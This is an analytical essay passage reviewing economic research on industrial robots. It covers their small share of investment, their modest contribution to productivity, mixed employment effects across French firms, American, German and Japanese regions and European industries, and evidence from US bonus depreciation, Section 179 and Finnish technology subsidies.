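*Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) estimates robot spending in nine rich countries by multiplying the International Federation of Robotics' robot counts by an average price of €45,000. Robots made up less than 0.3% of all spending on equipment and less than 0.1% of total investment. Firms spent about €11 per worker a year on robots, compared with €848 on information and communication equipment and €1,722 on software and data.

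Because the price leaves out peripheral equipment, Benmelech and Zator checked the figure another way. Using the accounts of almost 55,000 large manufacturing firms in 23 European countries, they measured how much capital spending rose in industries and years with more robot deliveries. They estimate that robots and related spending make up 2.1% of manufacturers' capital spending, and 15.3% in car making. Almost no robots are used outside manufacturing, so the share for the whole economy is again about 0.3%.

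The same regressions give some evidence on whether robots add to a firm's investment or replace other purchases. Total capital spending rises with robot deliveries, mostly at large firms, which would not happen if firms paid for robots entirely by cancelling other machines. In one version of the regression, the rise is only about a third as large, so firms may have cancelled some other purchases. Benmelech and Zator did not test for replacement directly. An industry with good prospects would also buy more robots and more of everything else, so the correlation does not establish whether robots themselves add to investment.

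Robot orders are too small to lift demand much in a slump. Total investment is roughly a fifth of GDP in rich countries, and robots make up less than 0.1% of that investment, or less than 0.02% of GDP. If firms doubled their robot purchases in the year after a trough, and spent twice that increase on peripherals, the extra demand would still be below 0.06% of GDP.

Benmelech and Zator also followed workplaces in Germany, where robots are more common than in almost any other country. A 2019 survey still found that at least 95% of German workplaces had none. Between 2011 and 2016, employment grew by about 10 percentage points more at workplaces with robots or similar machines than at others of the same size and industry. This difference doesn't measure the effect of robots, because firms that adopt new technology were already more productive and more innovative.

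To look for losses elsewhere, they compared industries that added many robots with industries that added few, both in areas where firms adopt technology quickly and in areas where they adopt it slowly. From 2005 to 2015, each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 0.2% to 0.4% lower employment growth in the fast-adopting areas, though neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual levels. For Germany as a whole, they estimated the loss at about 0.03% of employment a year.

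In Germany, the employment loss from 2005 to 2010 was 0.3% to 0.6% per robot, and the larger estimate is significant. From 2010 to 2015 it was close to zero. Any jobs lost to robots therefore disappeared in the half of the decade that contained the recession, as pessimists would predict, but robots did not hold back hiring in the recovery. The study was not designed to compare the two phases, and its five-year averages are too coarse to show whether the loss happened during the slump itself. Benmelech and Zator also found more automation at firms that had trouble finding workers, which suggests that many of the robots did not replace anyone.

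### Why the gains come late

A new robot rarely improves a factory in its first months. The firm has to redesign the line, connect the robot to its computers, and retrain workers, which takes engineers' time away from production. National accounts count the engineers' hours as labour but mostly don't count the reorganised factory as output, so measured productivity can fall even when the investment is sensible.

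Suppose a plant that makes $10 million of goods a year installs robots. In the first year, disruption cuts its output by 4%, or $400,000. In the second year, output is back to where it would have been without the robots, and in the third it is 6% higher, a gain of $50,000 a month. The plant makes up its early loss after two years and eight months. By Fatás and Mihov's measure, American recoveries last at most seven quarters, so a plant that ordered its robots at the trough would lower output during the recovery and raise it only in the expansion that followed.

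The evidence for such a dip is weaker than the argument for it. Schneider cites Du and Lin, who found a U-shaped relationship in China, in which TFP falls as firms or places begin to use robots and rises only once they use more. Almeida and Sequeira found that robots lowered productivity where their use was lightest, raised it most in the middle of the range, and made no difference at the top. Both results relate productivity to how many robots are in use, not how long ago a firm bought them, so they do not show how long the delay lasts. Schneider also found smaller gains among users whose productivity was initially below the median, which makes it less likely that robots would quickly rescue firms weakened by a recession.

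Workers who leave automated factories can also lower average productivity by moving into less productive sectors. Schneider reports that Capello and colleagues found no effect of robots on labour productivity in 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017, when much of the continent was recovering. Their main explanation is that people moved from manufacturing into such sectors.

### Three years of robots against the Great Recession

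Real GDP in the United States fell by about 4% between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Suppose the contribution Graetz and Michaels found, 0.36% a year, had started at the trough with no delay or dip, and every gain in output per hour had become extra GDP. After three years, output would have been about 1.1% above the trough (1.0036³ = 1.0108). If GDP was 100 before the recession and 96 at the trough, that recovers about one of the four lost points.

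The same sum with the other estimates gives less:

| Contribution per year | Gain after three years | Share of the 4% fall recovered | Years to recover all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 points (Graetz and Michaels, 17-country average) | 1.1% | 26% | 11 |
| 0.18 points (half of that, in line with Bekhtiar and colleagues) | 0.5% | 13% | 23 |
| 0.16 points (Cette and colleagues, United States, 2005–2022) | 0.5% | 12% | 26 |
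| 0.0011 points (the same, from robots' cost) | 0.003% | 0.1% | about 3,700 |

Even the top row overstates how much robots helped close the gap. Robots were already adding to American growth before 2007, so their usual contribution is part of the pre-recession trend, and continuing at the same rate would not bring output any closer to that trend. The gap was also about 7% rather than 4%, because normal growth of 2% a year would have put output 3% above its peak by mid-2009. To help close it, robots would have had to contribute more than before, but American robot purchases fell in 2009.

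The other generous assumption is that higher output per hour leads to higher GDP. If a firm becomes 1% more productive but its orders stay the same, it needs fewer hours of work to fill them, so GDP rises only if customers buy more.

Robots alone therefore add too little to drive a recovery on any of these estimates, but over decades they can raise output per hour a good deal. A contribution of 0.36 percentage points a year makes output per hour 5% higher after 14 years and 11% higher after 30. If the more generous method is right, Germany's 0.63 points a year add up to more than 6% between 1995 and 2005, and Japan's 0.78 points a year add up to about 17% between 1975 and 1995.

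Those gains lasted only while the number of robots per hour worked was rising quickly. In Japan that number fell from 1998 to 2003 and again after 2009, partly because car and electronics makers moved production abroad, and the contribution of robots to growth turned negative and then went to zero. A country gets the boost once, as its factories install robots, and the returns diminish as it adds more. This is a reason to expect industrial robots to contribute less in the next thirty years than in the last thirty, unless they become useful in many more kinds of work.

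Other kinds of automation may add more to growth than robots do. Benmelech and Zator compared spending on robots since 1995 with American spending on computer equipment since 1980. Robots began with the larger share of investment, but computer spending rose sharply after about ten years and robot spending never did. Cette and colleagues also find that information and communication technology has added much more to growth than robots have. Much of that technology, which now includes AI data centres, helps people do their work instead of doing it for them, so not all of its contribution can be credited to automation.

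## Employment in firms, industries and regions that adopt robots

Robots could affect how many people firms hire back after a slump, even if they add too little to output to end it. Economists get different answers depending on whom they count. In France, firms that bought robots added workers, but their industries probably lost jobs. American regions whose industries installed many robots lost jobs, while German regions with many robots did not and Japanese ones gained jobs.

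### French robot buyers and their rivals

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, customs records, tax files and suppliers' client lists. Only 598 firms, about 1%, bought robots, but these firms employed a fifth of all the workers because large firms are much more likely to buy robots. Twelve of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought them, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer (*Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"*).

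Hours worked grew 10.9% more at firms that bought robots than at other firms of similar size and productivity in the same industry and area. Value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and other supplies, grew about 20% more. Because value added grew faster than the wage bill, workers' share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points.

A firm can grow like this by taking customers from firms without robots, as the first table maker to automate did in the earlier example. To measure this effect, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the average share of each firm's markets held by rivals that had bought robots, weighted by the firm's sales in each market. Suppose a firm makes half its sales in car seats, where robot buyers hold 40% of the market, and half in garden chairs, where they hold 10%. Its rivals' robot adoption is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. They compared firms that had the same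 main industry but sold different amounts in other industries. For each additional 10 percentage points of adoption by rivals, a firm's hours worked fell by 2.5%.

The effect on all of manufacturing is the sum of the buyers' gain and the rivals' loss:

| | Estimated effect on a firm's hours | How much of manufacturing it applies to | Effect on total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying robots | +3.5% | 20% of workers are at buyers | +0.7% |
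| Facing rivals with robots | −2.5% per 10 points of adoption | rivals' adoption averages 15.6% | −3.9% |
| Both | | | −3.2% |

This is how firms that buy robots can expand while a 20-point rise in robot adoption goes with a 3.2% fall in industry employment.

The table uses a gain of 3.5% for buyers instead of 10.9%. The larger figure weights all firms equally, so a small workshop counts as much as a car maker. The smaller one weights firms by hours and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Weighting by size is right for counting jobs, but the result depends on it. The unweighted estimates are a gain of 10.6% for buyers and a loss of 1.05% for every 10 percentage points of adoption by rivals. The same sum then gives 2.1% − 1.6%, a gain of about 0.5%. The evidence for a loss therefore comes from large employers.

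The size of the loss is also uncertain. Given the margin of error on the rivals' losses alone, the total could be anywhere from about zero to −6.5%. In their appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues get −4.1% when they allow for differences in productivity between firms, and −1.2% when they compare firms within broader industries. When they compare whole industries, a 20-point rise in adoption goes with a fall in hours of between 1.4% and 2.9%, but none of the four estimates is significant at the 5% level.

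Dizikes (2020) writes in *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle*, an MIT news office article, that the rise in robot use "led to" the 3.2% decline. The abstract by Acemoglu and colleagues more accurately describes the relationship as an "overall negative association". They acknowledge that their method also can't detect jobs that cheaper French goods created in other industries.

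### Growing firms buy robots

Firms tend to buy robots when orders are rising, so some of the growth at firms that buy them probably isn't caused by the robots. Acemoglu and colleagues raise this problem and control for each firm's size and productivity in 2010, but they can't observe its prospects.

The study's measure of growth makes the problem worse. It records whether a firm bought a robot at any time between 2010 and 2015, and compares the firm's hours in 2010 with its hours in 2015. If a firm bought its first robot in the autumn of 2015, nearly all the growth the study credits to robots happened before the robot arrived.

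Selection may also distort the estimate for rivals. Robot buyers tend to be large and successful, and their rivals would lose customers even if the buyers' advantage came from better products or management. Part of the 2.5% loss may therefore be due to ordinary competition from strong firms.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to buy robots. To try to correct for this selection, they gave more weight to firms without robots that had resembled the buyers beforehand. Buyers still ended up with about 10% more jobs, while firms that did not adopt robots lost a substantial number. This makes the French result more believable, but the method only corrects for differences recorded in the data, which usually don't include things like a promising new contract.

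Deng and colleagues' study of German plants shows how hard it is to tell whether robots increase hiring or growing plants buy robots. New hires jumped 24% in the year the plants adopted robots, which is very early for lower prices from automation to have attracted more customers. Many of these plants were probably expanding already and bought robots as part of the expansion.

In Italy, Bisio and colleagues (2025) followed firms that imported automation equipment between 2011 and 2019. Employment rose on average, but the gains were at small firms, and the displacement effect was stronger at medium-sized and large ones. This fits the gap between the weighted and unweighted French estimates, since an average that counts every firm equally mostly reflects small firms, while most robots are in large ones.

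The best test would be to give machines to some firms and not to others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects. Economists have come closer to such a test by studying Finnish subsidies for machinery.

### American regions

Comparing regions instead of firms captures more of the job losses. If a firm that buys robots takes business from a rival in the same region, the region's total employment includes both firms. It also reflects job losses at other local businesses, such as a café that closes after the rival lays people off.

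Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. Nobody counts robots by commuting zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure from the industries it had. For each of 19 industries they calculated

robot penetration = robots added per 1,000 workers − (output growth × robots per 1,000 workers at the start).

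The subtraction removes the robots that an industry would have added simply by growing. If an industry began with 10 robots per 1,000 workers, added 25 and increased its output by 20%, its penetration is 25 − 0.2 × 10 = 23. A zone's exposure is the average penetration of its industries, with each industry weighted by its share of the zone's jobs:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × robot penetration).

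Suppose robot penetration is 40 per 1,000 workers in car making and 0.3 in every other industry. A zone with 10% of its jobs in car making has an exposure of about 4.3 robots per 1,000 workers, and a zone with 1% has about 0.7. The actual gap between Detroit, one of the most exposed zones, and West Palm Beach in Florida, one of the least, is about nine robots per 1,000 workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's instrument was robot penetration in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might have little relevance to the United States. They also used each commuting zone's mix of jobs in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

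Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. About 60% of people work, so one robot per 1,000 workers is 0.6 robots per 1,000 people. Dividing 0.0039 by 0.0006 gives about six jobs lost per robot. These include jobs in construction, shops and personal services, where local spending fell. About three-quarters of the extra people without work had stopped looking for it, so the unemployment rate would capture only about a quarter of the fall in employment.

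The local figure overstates the national loss because it leaves out the lower prices and higher incomes that robots bring to every zone. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to include these gains and estimated a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. The model assumes that robots cut costs by 30% and that each robot does the work of three people. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about this estimate than about the local one.

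The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so the national estimate implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs over 14 years. The country lost 7.5 million jobs in the Great Recession. Even if the estimate is right, robots had a small effect on total employment, although the losses were severe in places like Detroit.

The main doubt about these results concerns the car industry, which had 38% of the robots. The share of jobs in car making explains 67% of the variation in exposure between zones, so other problems in car-making zones could be mistaken for effects of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of robots in car making and in other industries separately and found that they were similar. They also found that employment in exposed and unexposed zones had followed similar trends between 1970 and 1990. These checks make it unlikely that other problems in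 the car industry explain all of the results. But the estimate for other industries is less precise, and the earlier trends would not show a decline in American car making that began after 1990.

### Why Germany and Japan differ

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to Germany, using social security records from 1994 to 2014. Regions with more exposure to robots lost manufacturing jobs, but they gained as many in services, mostly in firms that serve other businesses. An earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot and found no evidence that total employment fell.

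Dauth and colleagues found that the losses fell mainly on people who had not yet started work. Manufacturers that automated kept most of their existing staff, often moving them into better-paid jobs in the same plant, but hired fewer young people. Young people found work in services instead, and more of them chose university over vocational training. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily recover them.

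If robots replace future hires rather than current staff, few people lose a job because of them, but firms have fewer openings in a recovery, which would hurt school-leavers most. This is only an inference from the results of Dauth and colleagues, who did not study recoveries separately.

Union strength is one proposed explanation for the contrast with the United States. Germany's loss of manufacturing jobs was about half as large as the American one and was concentrated in regions with weak unions. Strong unions can press employers to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. This helps to explain why fewer factory jobs disappeared in Germany, but not why services grew enough to make up for those that did.

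Part of the reason may be that Germany makes many of the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that its exports of robot-related equipment per worker are more than six times those of the United States. Designing, selling and servicing these machines creates work, some of it in business services. Neither team measured the size of this effect.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that robots increased employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. They used the price of robots instead of the number of robots in other countries. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, car makers, who weld a lot, had more reason to buy robots than electronics makers, who mostly assemble. Industries whose robots fell in price faster installed more of them and employed more people, and so did the regions where those industries were.

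This approach has its own weakness. Car makers buy so many welding robots that growth in car making could have lowered their price, because robot makers can build large numbers more cheaply. The gain in jobs would then be partly a cause of cheaper robots instead of a result. The Japanese figures are also hard to compare with the others because, as Dauth and colleagues note, Japan made a major change in which machines it counts as robots.

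Exports may also help explain the contrast, and they raise the French problem again at the level of countries. Japanese and German manufacturers sell much of their output abroad. If a Japanese car maker uses robots to cut its prices and takes sales from an American one, Japan's employment figures include the new jobs but not the ones lost in America. Not every country can gain this way at once, so the Japanese result may be correct for Japan but a poor guide to how robots affect employment worldwide.

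### European industries

American industries that installed more robots lost jobs relative to other industries, even though their value added grew faster. By one of Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 0.9% fewer jobs between 1993 and 2007. The pattern in Europe is less clear.

Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Robots, ICT and employment*, studied up to 23 industries in each of 20 European countries between 1995 and 2020 for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. They describe the countries as members of the European Union, although the sample includes Norway, which is not a member. The sample lacks Spain and Germany, which is one of the world's heaviest users of robots.

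On average, they found no significant link between robots and employment. They then separated industries that already had some robots in 1995 from those that had none, and looked at how much each spent on information and communication technology (ICT) relative to its fixed assets. The table gives the change in yearly employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a large (one standard deviation) increase in robots. "Low" and "high" are the 10th and 90th percentiles of ICT spending.

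| | Low ICT spending | High ICT spending |
|---|---|---|
| Industry with no robots in 1995 | just under +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Industry with some robots in 1995 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Bosone and colleagues suggest that a firm new to robots needs extra people to install and run them, and must retrain its existing staff. Where workers already know the technology, the firm can more easily replace some of them with more machines. Heavy spending on both robots and computers then reduces employment growth.

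The explanation is reasonable, but the table's figures are for an unusually large increase in robots, about 7 per 100 workers. Nine-tenths of the industries added fewer than 4, and the median added 0.18, so the effects would be about a fortieth as large for a typical industry. The −0.4 estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers calculate that the link becomes significantly negative only when ICT spending exceeds 1.4% of fixed assets. The table's high column is at 1.1%, and only about 5% of industries passed 1.4%.

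The evidence for gains in industries that started without robots is also weak. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when Bosone and colleagues start their analysis in 2000 instead of 1995. Fewer than a quarter of the industries had any robots in 1995, so the bottom row of the table is based on at most 75 cases.

These figures are also associations rather than effects. Bosone and colleagues adjusted for trade and for differences between countries and between industries, but they did not use an instrumental variable. An industry whose sales are growing will hire people and buy robots, just as a growing firm does, which could account for some of the positive figures. The negative figure is harder to explain this way. If unmeasured growth pushes all the estimates upwards, the true effect in industries with many robots and computers could be more negative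 than −0.4.

### What the average study finds

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic pooled 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19. They found that researchers and journals favour estimates that show negative effects, especially on wages. After they corrected for this, the average effect on both employment and wages was close to zero.

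Schneider found the opposite bias in research on productivity, where positive results are much more likely to be published. Robots therefore probably raise output less and harm workers less than typical studies of each effect suggest.

But robots can still affect people's jobs when the average effect is near zero. Pooled estimates combine firms that buy robots with industries and regions, which include both winners and losers. A gain of 10% at Spanish robot buyers and a loss in Detroit could partly cancel out in the average, but the Spanish jobs wouldn't help people in Detroit. To estimate the net employment effect, it is better to start with regional studies and then consider what they miss, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did.

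### Through the slump and the recovery

Most of these studies can't show whether robots hold back hiring after a recession. The German study compares 1994 with 2014 and the BIS study compares 1995 with 2020, so each combines several recessions and expansions in a single change. Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main analysis in 2007 because the Great Recession might have distorted the results.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also ran a version of their analysis that continued to 2014. The effect on the share of people in work was about 40% smaller than in the version that ended in 2007, and the estimated loss fell from six jobs per robot to about four. The loss should have grown if robots had stopped jobs from returning after the recession. The effect on wages was about 40% larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the exposed zones kept falling relative to those elsewhere, which made workers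 there cheaper to hire and brought back some of the jobs.

Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, divided the period into shorter intervals. They mainly studied applications for disability benefits, but they also used Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to study employment in 557 commuting zones from 2004 to 2016. The table shows the change in the share of people in work, in percentage points, for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. Asterisks mark changes significant at the 1% level.

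| | All working ages | Ages 55 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007, expansion | −0.19* | −0.26* |
| 2007–2010, mostly recession | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 2010–2013, recovery | +0.14* | +0.16* |
| 2013–2016, expansion | +0.20* | +0.32* |

Employment in zones with more robots fell relative to other zones before the recession, changed about as much as elsewhere during it, and then grew faster. This is almost the reverse of what pessimists expect. Over the whole period, the share of people in work rose slightly more in the zones with more robots. Applications for disability benefits fell there, by about 8 per 100,000 working-age people for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. Applications would probably have risen if robots had been pushing many older workers out of their jobs.

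However, Altindag and colleagues used a single measure of exposure, the robots added between 2004 and 2016, for all four periods. The table therefore shows how employment changed in places that added many robots over those 12 years, not what happened after firms installed them. A zone could have lost jobs in 2005 but added most of its robots in 2012.

The concentration of robots in car making is an even bigger problem here than in the earlier study. The industry took 81% of the robots installed in the United States between 2004 and 2016, and Altindag and colleagues calculate that their method in effect compares about two industries instead of 19. Jobs in American car making grew by 22% between 2013 and 2018, and the exposed zones would have shared in that growth whatever effect robots had. The researchers checked whether the car industry explained the fall in disability applications and found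 that it did not, but they don't report the same checks for employment.

The car industry can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Car sales collapsed in 2008 and 2009. If exposure only measured dependence on cars, the exposed zones should have done very badly between 2007 and 2010, but the estimate for those years is close to zero.

Benmelech and Zator's estimates for Germany have similar timing, with job losses between 2005 and 2010 and almost none between 2010 and 2015. Germany and the United States have very different labour laws and had very different recessions, so the two sets of estimates together are better evidence than the American figures alone. The regional figures do not show robots holding back hiring in either country once output was growing again.

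The French study is the main evidence on the other side. It covers 2010 to 2015, a weak recovery after the trough of 2009, and is the only study here that links robot purchases in such a period to lower employment across an industry. It implies a loss of 3.2% over five years, with a margin of error that reaches almost to zero. A region can add jobs while an industry loses them if people who leave manufacturing find service jobs nearby, as they did in Germany. The French firm data cover only manufacturing, so they can't show whether that happened in France.

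## Tax breaks and subsidies for new machinery

Growing firms buy machines, so it is hard to tell whether the machines or the growth led them to hire. Investment subsidies allow a better comparison, because a change in the law makes equipment cheaper for some firms than for others, whatever their prospects. Governments have often used these subsidies to fight recessions, as the United States did after 2001 and again from 2008, and as Australia, Austria, Germany and New Zealand did in the pandemic. But the subsidies cover nearly every kind of machinery, and robots are a tiny share of equipment spending, so studies of them mostly test whether machines in general replace workers.

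### How bonus depreciation works

A firm can deduct wages from its taxable profits in the year it pays them, but it normally has to spread the deduction for a machine over several years, on a schedule set by the tax authorities. Bonus depreciation lets the firm deduct some or all of the machine's price at once. The total deduction stays the same, but the firm gets the tax saving earlier.

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives the example of a firm that buys $1 million of computers when the tax rate is 35%. The table shows the tax saved each year, in thousands of dollars.

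| | Year of purchase | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | 70.0 | 112.0 | 67.2 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 20.2 | 350 | 311 |
| 50% bonus | 210.0 | 56.0 | 33.6 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 350 | 331 |

The last column gives each year's saving in today's money. A firm that can earn 7% a year values $107 next year at $100 now, so it divides the first year's saving by 1.07, the second year's by 1.07², and so on. The bonus is worth about $20,000, or 2% of the price. The same calculation gives about $37,000 for a barge, whose cost is deducted over ten years under American tax rules, because the bonus brings forward deductions from further in the future. Industries that buy equipment with slower deductions therefore get a bigger discount, and most studies of the policy compare them with industries that get a smaller one.

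Congress introduced 30% bonus depreciation in early 2002, backdated it to September 2001, raised it to 50% in 2003 and let it lapse at the end of 2004. It brought back the 50% bonus in 2008 and raised it to 100% from September 2010 to the end of 2011. The rate then returned to 50% until the 2017 tax law set it at 100% again. The US Treasury estimated that this version would cost $285 billion between 2019 and 2028.

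Under the 2017 law, the bonus fell in steps from 2023, reaching 40% by the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, permanently restored the 100% bonus for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. It also lets manufacturers immediately deduct the cost of some new factory buildings. At today's 21% tax rate, the full bonus on the computers in the example is worth about $23,000. A permanent bonus is a weaker recovery tool than a temporary one, though, because a firm that can use it in any year has no tax reason to buy during a slump rather than later.

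### Firms bought more equipment

Zwick and Mahon studied the tax returns of more than 120,000 firms. Firms that benefited more from bonus depreciation increased their investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% more than other firms between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9% more between 2008 and 2010. The recessions themselves are unlikely to explain the gap, because they hit different industries. Investment that did not qualify for the bonus did not respond to it.

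These are large responses to a discount of a few per cent. Zwick and Mahon explain them by the immediate cash the tax break provides. In the example, the firm pays $140,000 less tax in the year of purchase, which matters a great deal if its bank has stopped lending. Small firms responded 95% more than big ones, and firms that paid no dividends or held little cash also responded more strongly. Loss-making firms, which would have received the benefit only in later years, did not respond.

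This supports the part of the demand-and-uncertainty view that blames tight credit for weak investment in slumps. It also means the bonus doesn't help firms that a recession has pushed into losses. The bonus is also poorly aimed at robots, since large firms are far more likely than small ones to buy them. Because Zwick and Mahon compared firms that gained more with firms that gained less, their figures don't show how much the policy raised investment nationwide.

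### Jobs in counties that gained most

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, tested whether the extra investment brought jobs. They measured each county's exposure as the share of its workers in the third of industries that gained most from the bonus. In New Jersey, this share was 16% in Hunterdon County and 56% in Atlantic County, which includes Atlantic City and its casino hotels. They compared the same industries in more and less exposed counties from 1997 to 2012.

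Before 2002, employment in more and less exposed counties had moved together. From 2003 to 2012, it was on average 2.1% higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The gain came by 2005, and employment did not rise further after Congress revived the bonus in 2008, although firms' investment responded even more strongly then. Total earnings also rose at first, but the gain had almost disappeared by 2012. Earnings per worker were 0.5% lower on average. In the industries most likely to lose jobs to automation, employment rose most in the early years and fell faster after 2006.

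That pattern could lend the pessimists some support, and an earlier draft by Garrett and colleagues interpreted almost the same employment figures pessimistically. It estimated that exposed counties also accumulated 3.3% more equipment. Equipment and jobs grew together until 2005, but from 2006 to 2010 a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to wages raised equipment per worker by 1.69%. The draft advised policymakers to "proceed with extreme caution". The final version, dated three months later, omits these estimates and concludes that the worst fears about the policy were overblown.

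The final version is rightly more cautious. Equipment in the exposed counties had been declining relative to other counties before the policy began, so the draft's estimate depended on a statistical correction. Garrett and colleagues had also built the county figures from national data on each industry's equipment. They suggest that firms may have replaced old machines at first, when they expected the bonus to be temporary, and moved to more capital-intensive production once they expected it to last. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

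Their estimate that each job cost between $20,000 and $50,000 is also doubtful. They calculated that the policy created 6.24 million jobs by multiplying the 109.3 million workers of 2001 by the 2.1% effect and by 2.72, the ratio of the average county's exposure to the gap between the two percentiles. That many jobs would be nearly 6% of employment, from a policy that cut the cost of equipment by about 2.25%, and close to the 7.5 million jobs the country lost in the Great Recession.

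Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that comparing counties cannot show whether the country gained any jobs, because some workers may have moved. In their earlier draft, measuring employment relative to population, which leaves out gains from people moving in, raised the estimated cost per job from $53,000 to $73,000. A third of the workers in the industries that gained most were in hotels and restaurants, so much of the equipment was probably ovens and refrigerators rather than machines that replace people.

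### Factories added workers but not productivity

Evidence from factories bears more directly on the question. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used confidential census data to follow American manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of plants in the industries that gained most from the bonus with the other two-thirds. The two groups had followed similar paths before the bonus began. The table shows how far the first group had moved ahead of the second, or fallen behind it, by 2011.

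| | Difference by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Stock of equipment and buildings | +7.8% |
| All workers | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers, such as managers and sales staff | +8.1% |
| Sales | +7.5% to +8.1% |
| Average pay per worker | −2.7% |
| Total factor productivity | −1.5% (not significant) |

On average, the subsidised machinery increased employment, but productivity did not rise. Sales grew no faster than employment, so output per worker did not noticeably improve either. The extra workers were disproportionately young, less educated, female, Black or Hispanic. Because these groups earn less on average, the change in the workforce accounts for 91% of the fall in average pay.

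American manufacturing lost 5.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2017, so some of the plants counted as adding the most workers may only have lost fewer than they otherwise would have.

Curtis and colleagues separate two reasons why cheaper machines change employment. A plant may use machines instead of people, or it may sell more because its costs have fallen and so need more of everything. They estimate the second effect by weighting the growth in each input by its share of costs:

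0.2 × 7.8% (capital) + 0.5 × 11.5% (production workers) + 0.3 × 8.1% (other workers) ≈ 10%.

The number of production workers grew by more than this 10%, so Curtis and colleagues conclude that these workers complement machines. For example, a plant that buys a new press needs someone to run it. The number of other workers grew by slightly less, which suggests that machines replaced a little of their work.

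The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. If capital is a fifth of costs and a 1% price cut raises sales by 3.5%, as Curtis and colleagues assume in their main version, a 10% expansion requires the cost of capital to fall by about 14%. The earlier deductions reduce it by only about 2.5%. Curtis and colleagues argue that firms that find it hard to borrow value the immediate cash far more than that, as Zwick and Mahon's results also suggest. Alternatively, the industries that gained most from the deductions may have been doing better for unrelated reasons. Employment at their plants jumped in 2002, while their capital built up gradually, so the new machines cannot explain all of the hiring.

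Several checks make it less likely that something other than the bonus explains these results. The plants' stock of equipment grew three times as much as their stock of buildings, which mostly did not qualify for the bonus. The industries that gained most from the bonus had not behaved differently from other industries in the 1991 recession. When Curtis and colleagues allowed for Chinese imports, the spread of robots and differences in skills and capital between plants, the average effect on employment fell only from 7.9% to 6.9%.

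They also found that the effect on employment was larger in industries that were adding more robots. The bonus could have led those industries to buy any kind of equipment, so this finding doesn't show the effect of robots themselves. But it counts against the fear that the subsidy reduced employment in the industries that were automating most.

The French study of robot buyers raises another possibility, that the plants took business from their rivals. Curtis and colleagues found similar job gains in data on whole industries, including plants that opened or closed, so the gains did not come mainly at the expense of other American plants in the same industry. They could still have come at the expense of other industries or factories abroad.

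### Small firms and routine jobs

Section 179 of the U.S. tax code lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, up to a yearly limit that rose from $24,000 in 2001 to $500,000 in 2011. It mainly helps small businesses, and each state decides whether to apply it to its own taxes. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, compared eligible and ineligible firms as states made the break more generous. Eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled staff, and within about two years they cut routine jobs. Total employment did not change significantly.

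Tuzel and Zhang's result conflicts with that of Curtis and colleagues, who found that routine workers also gained. The type of machine may explain part of the difference. Tuzel and Zhang's data include computer purchases at many workplaces, and a computer can take over a clerk's filing, whereas a new press still needs an operator. Their result also fits the earlier evidence that clerical jobs are more vulnerable than factory jobs when firms reorganise. If they are right, an investment subsidy could leave total employment unchanged in a recovery but make it harder for routine workers to find their old kind of job.

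### Subsidies for advanced machinery in Finland and Italy

The American policies subsidise ovens and barges as well as automated machines, whereas Finland ran a programme specifically for advanced technology. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022) compared manufacturers that won a subsidy with similar ones that did not. Winners were not chosen at random, so the researchers used text-analysis software to find similar firms.

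Firms that won subsidies sharply increased their investment in technology and hired more people, and the mix of skills among their workers did not change. Hirvonen and colleagues explain this by the way the Finnish firms used their new machines, which was mostly to make new types of product rather than to make the same products in a new way. A furniture maker who uses a machine to build the same table with less labour needs many more customers to keep everyone employed, while one who buys a machine that can cut curved wood may start making chairs and need people to make them.

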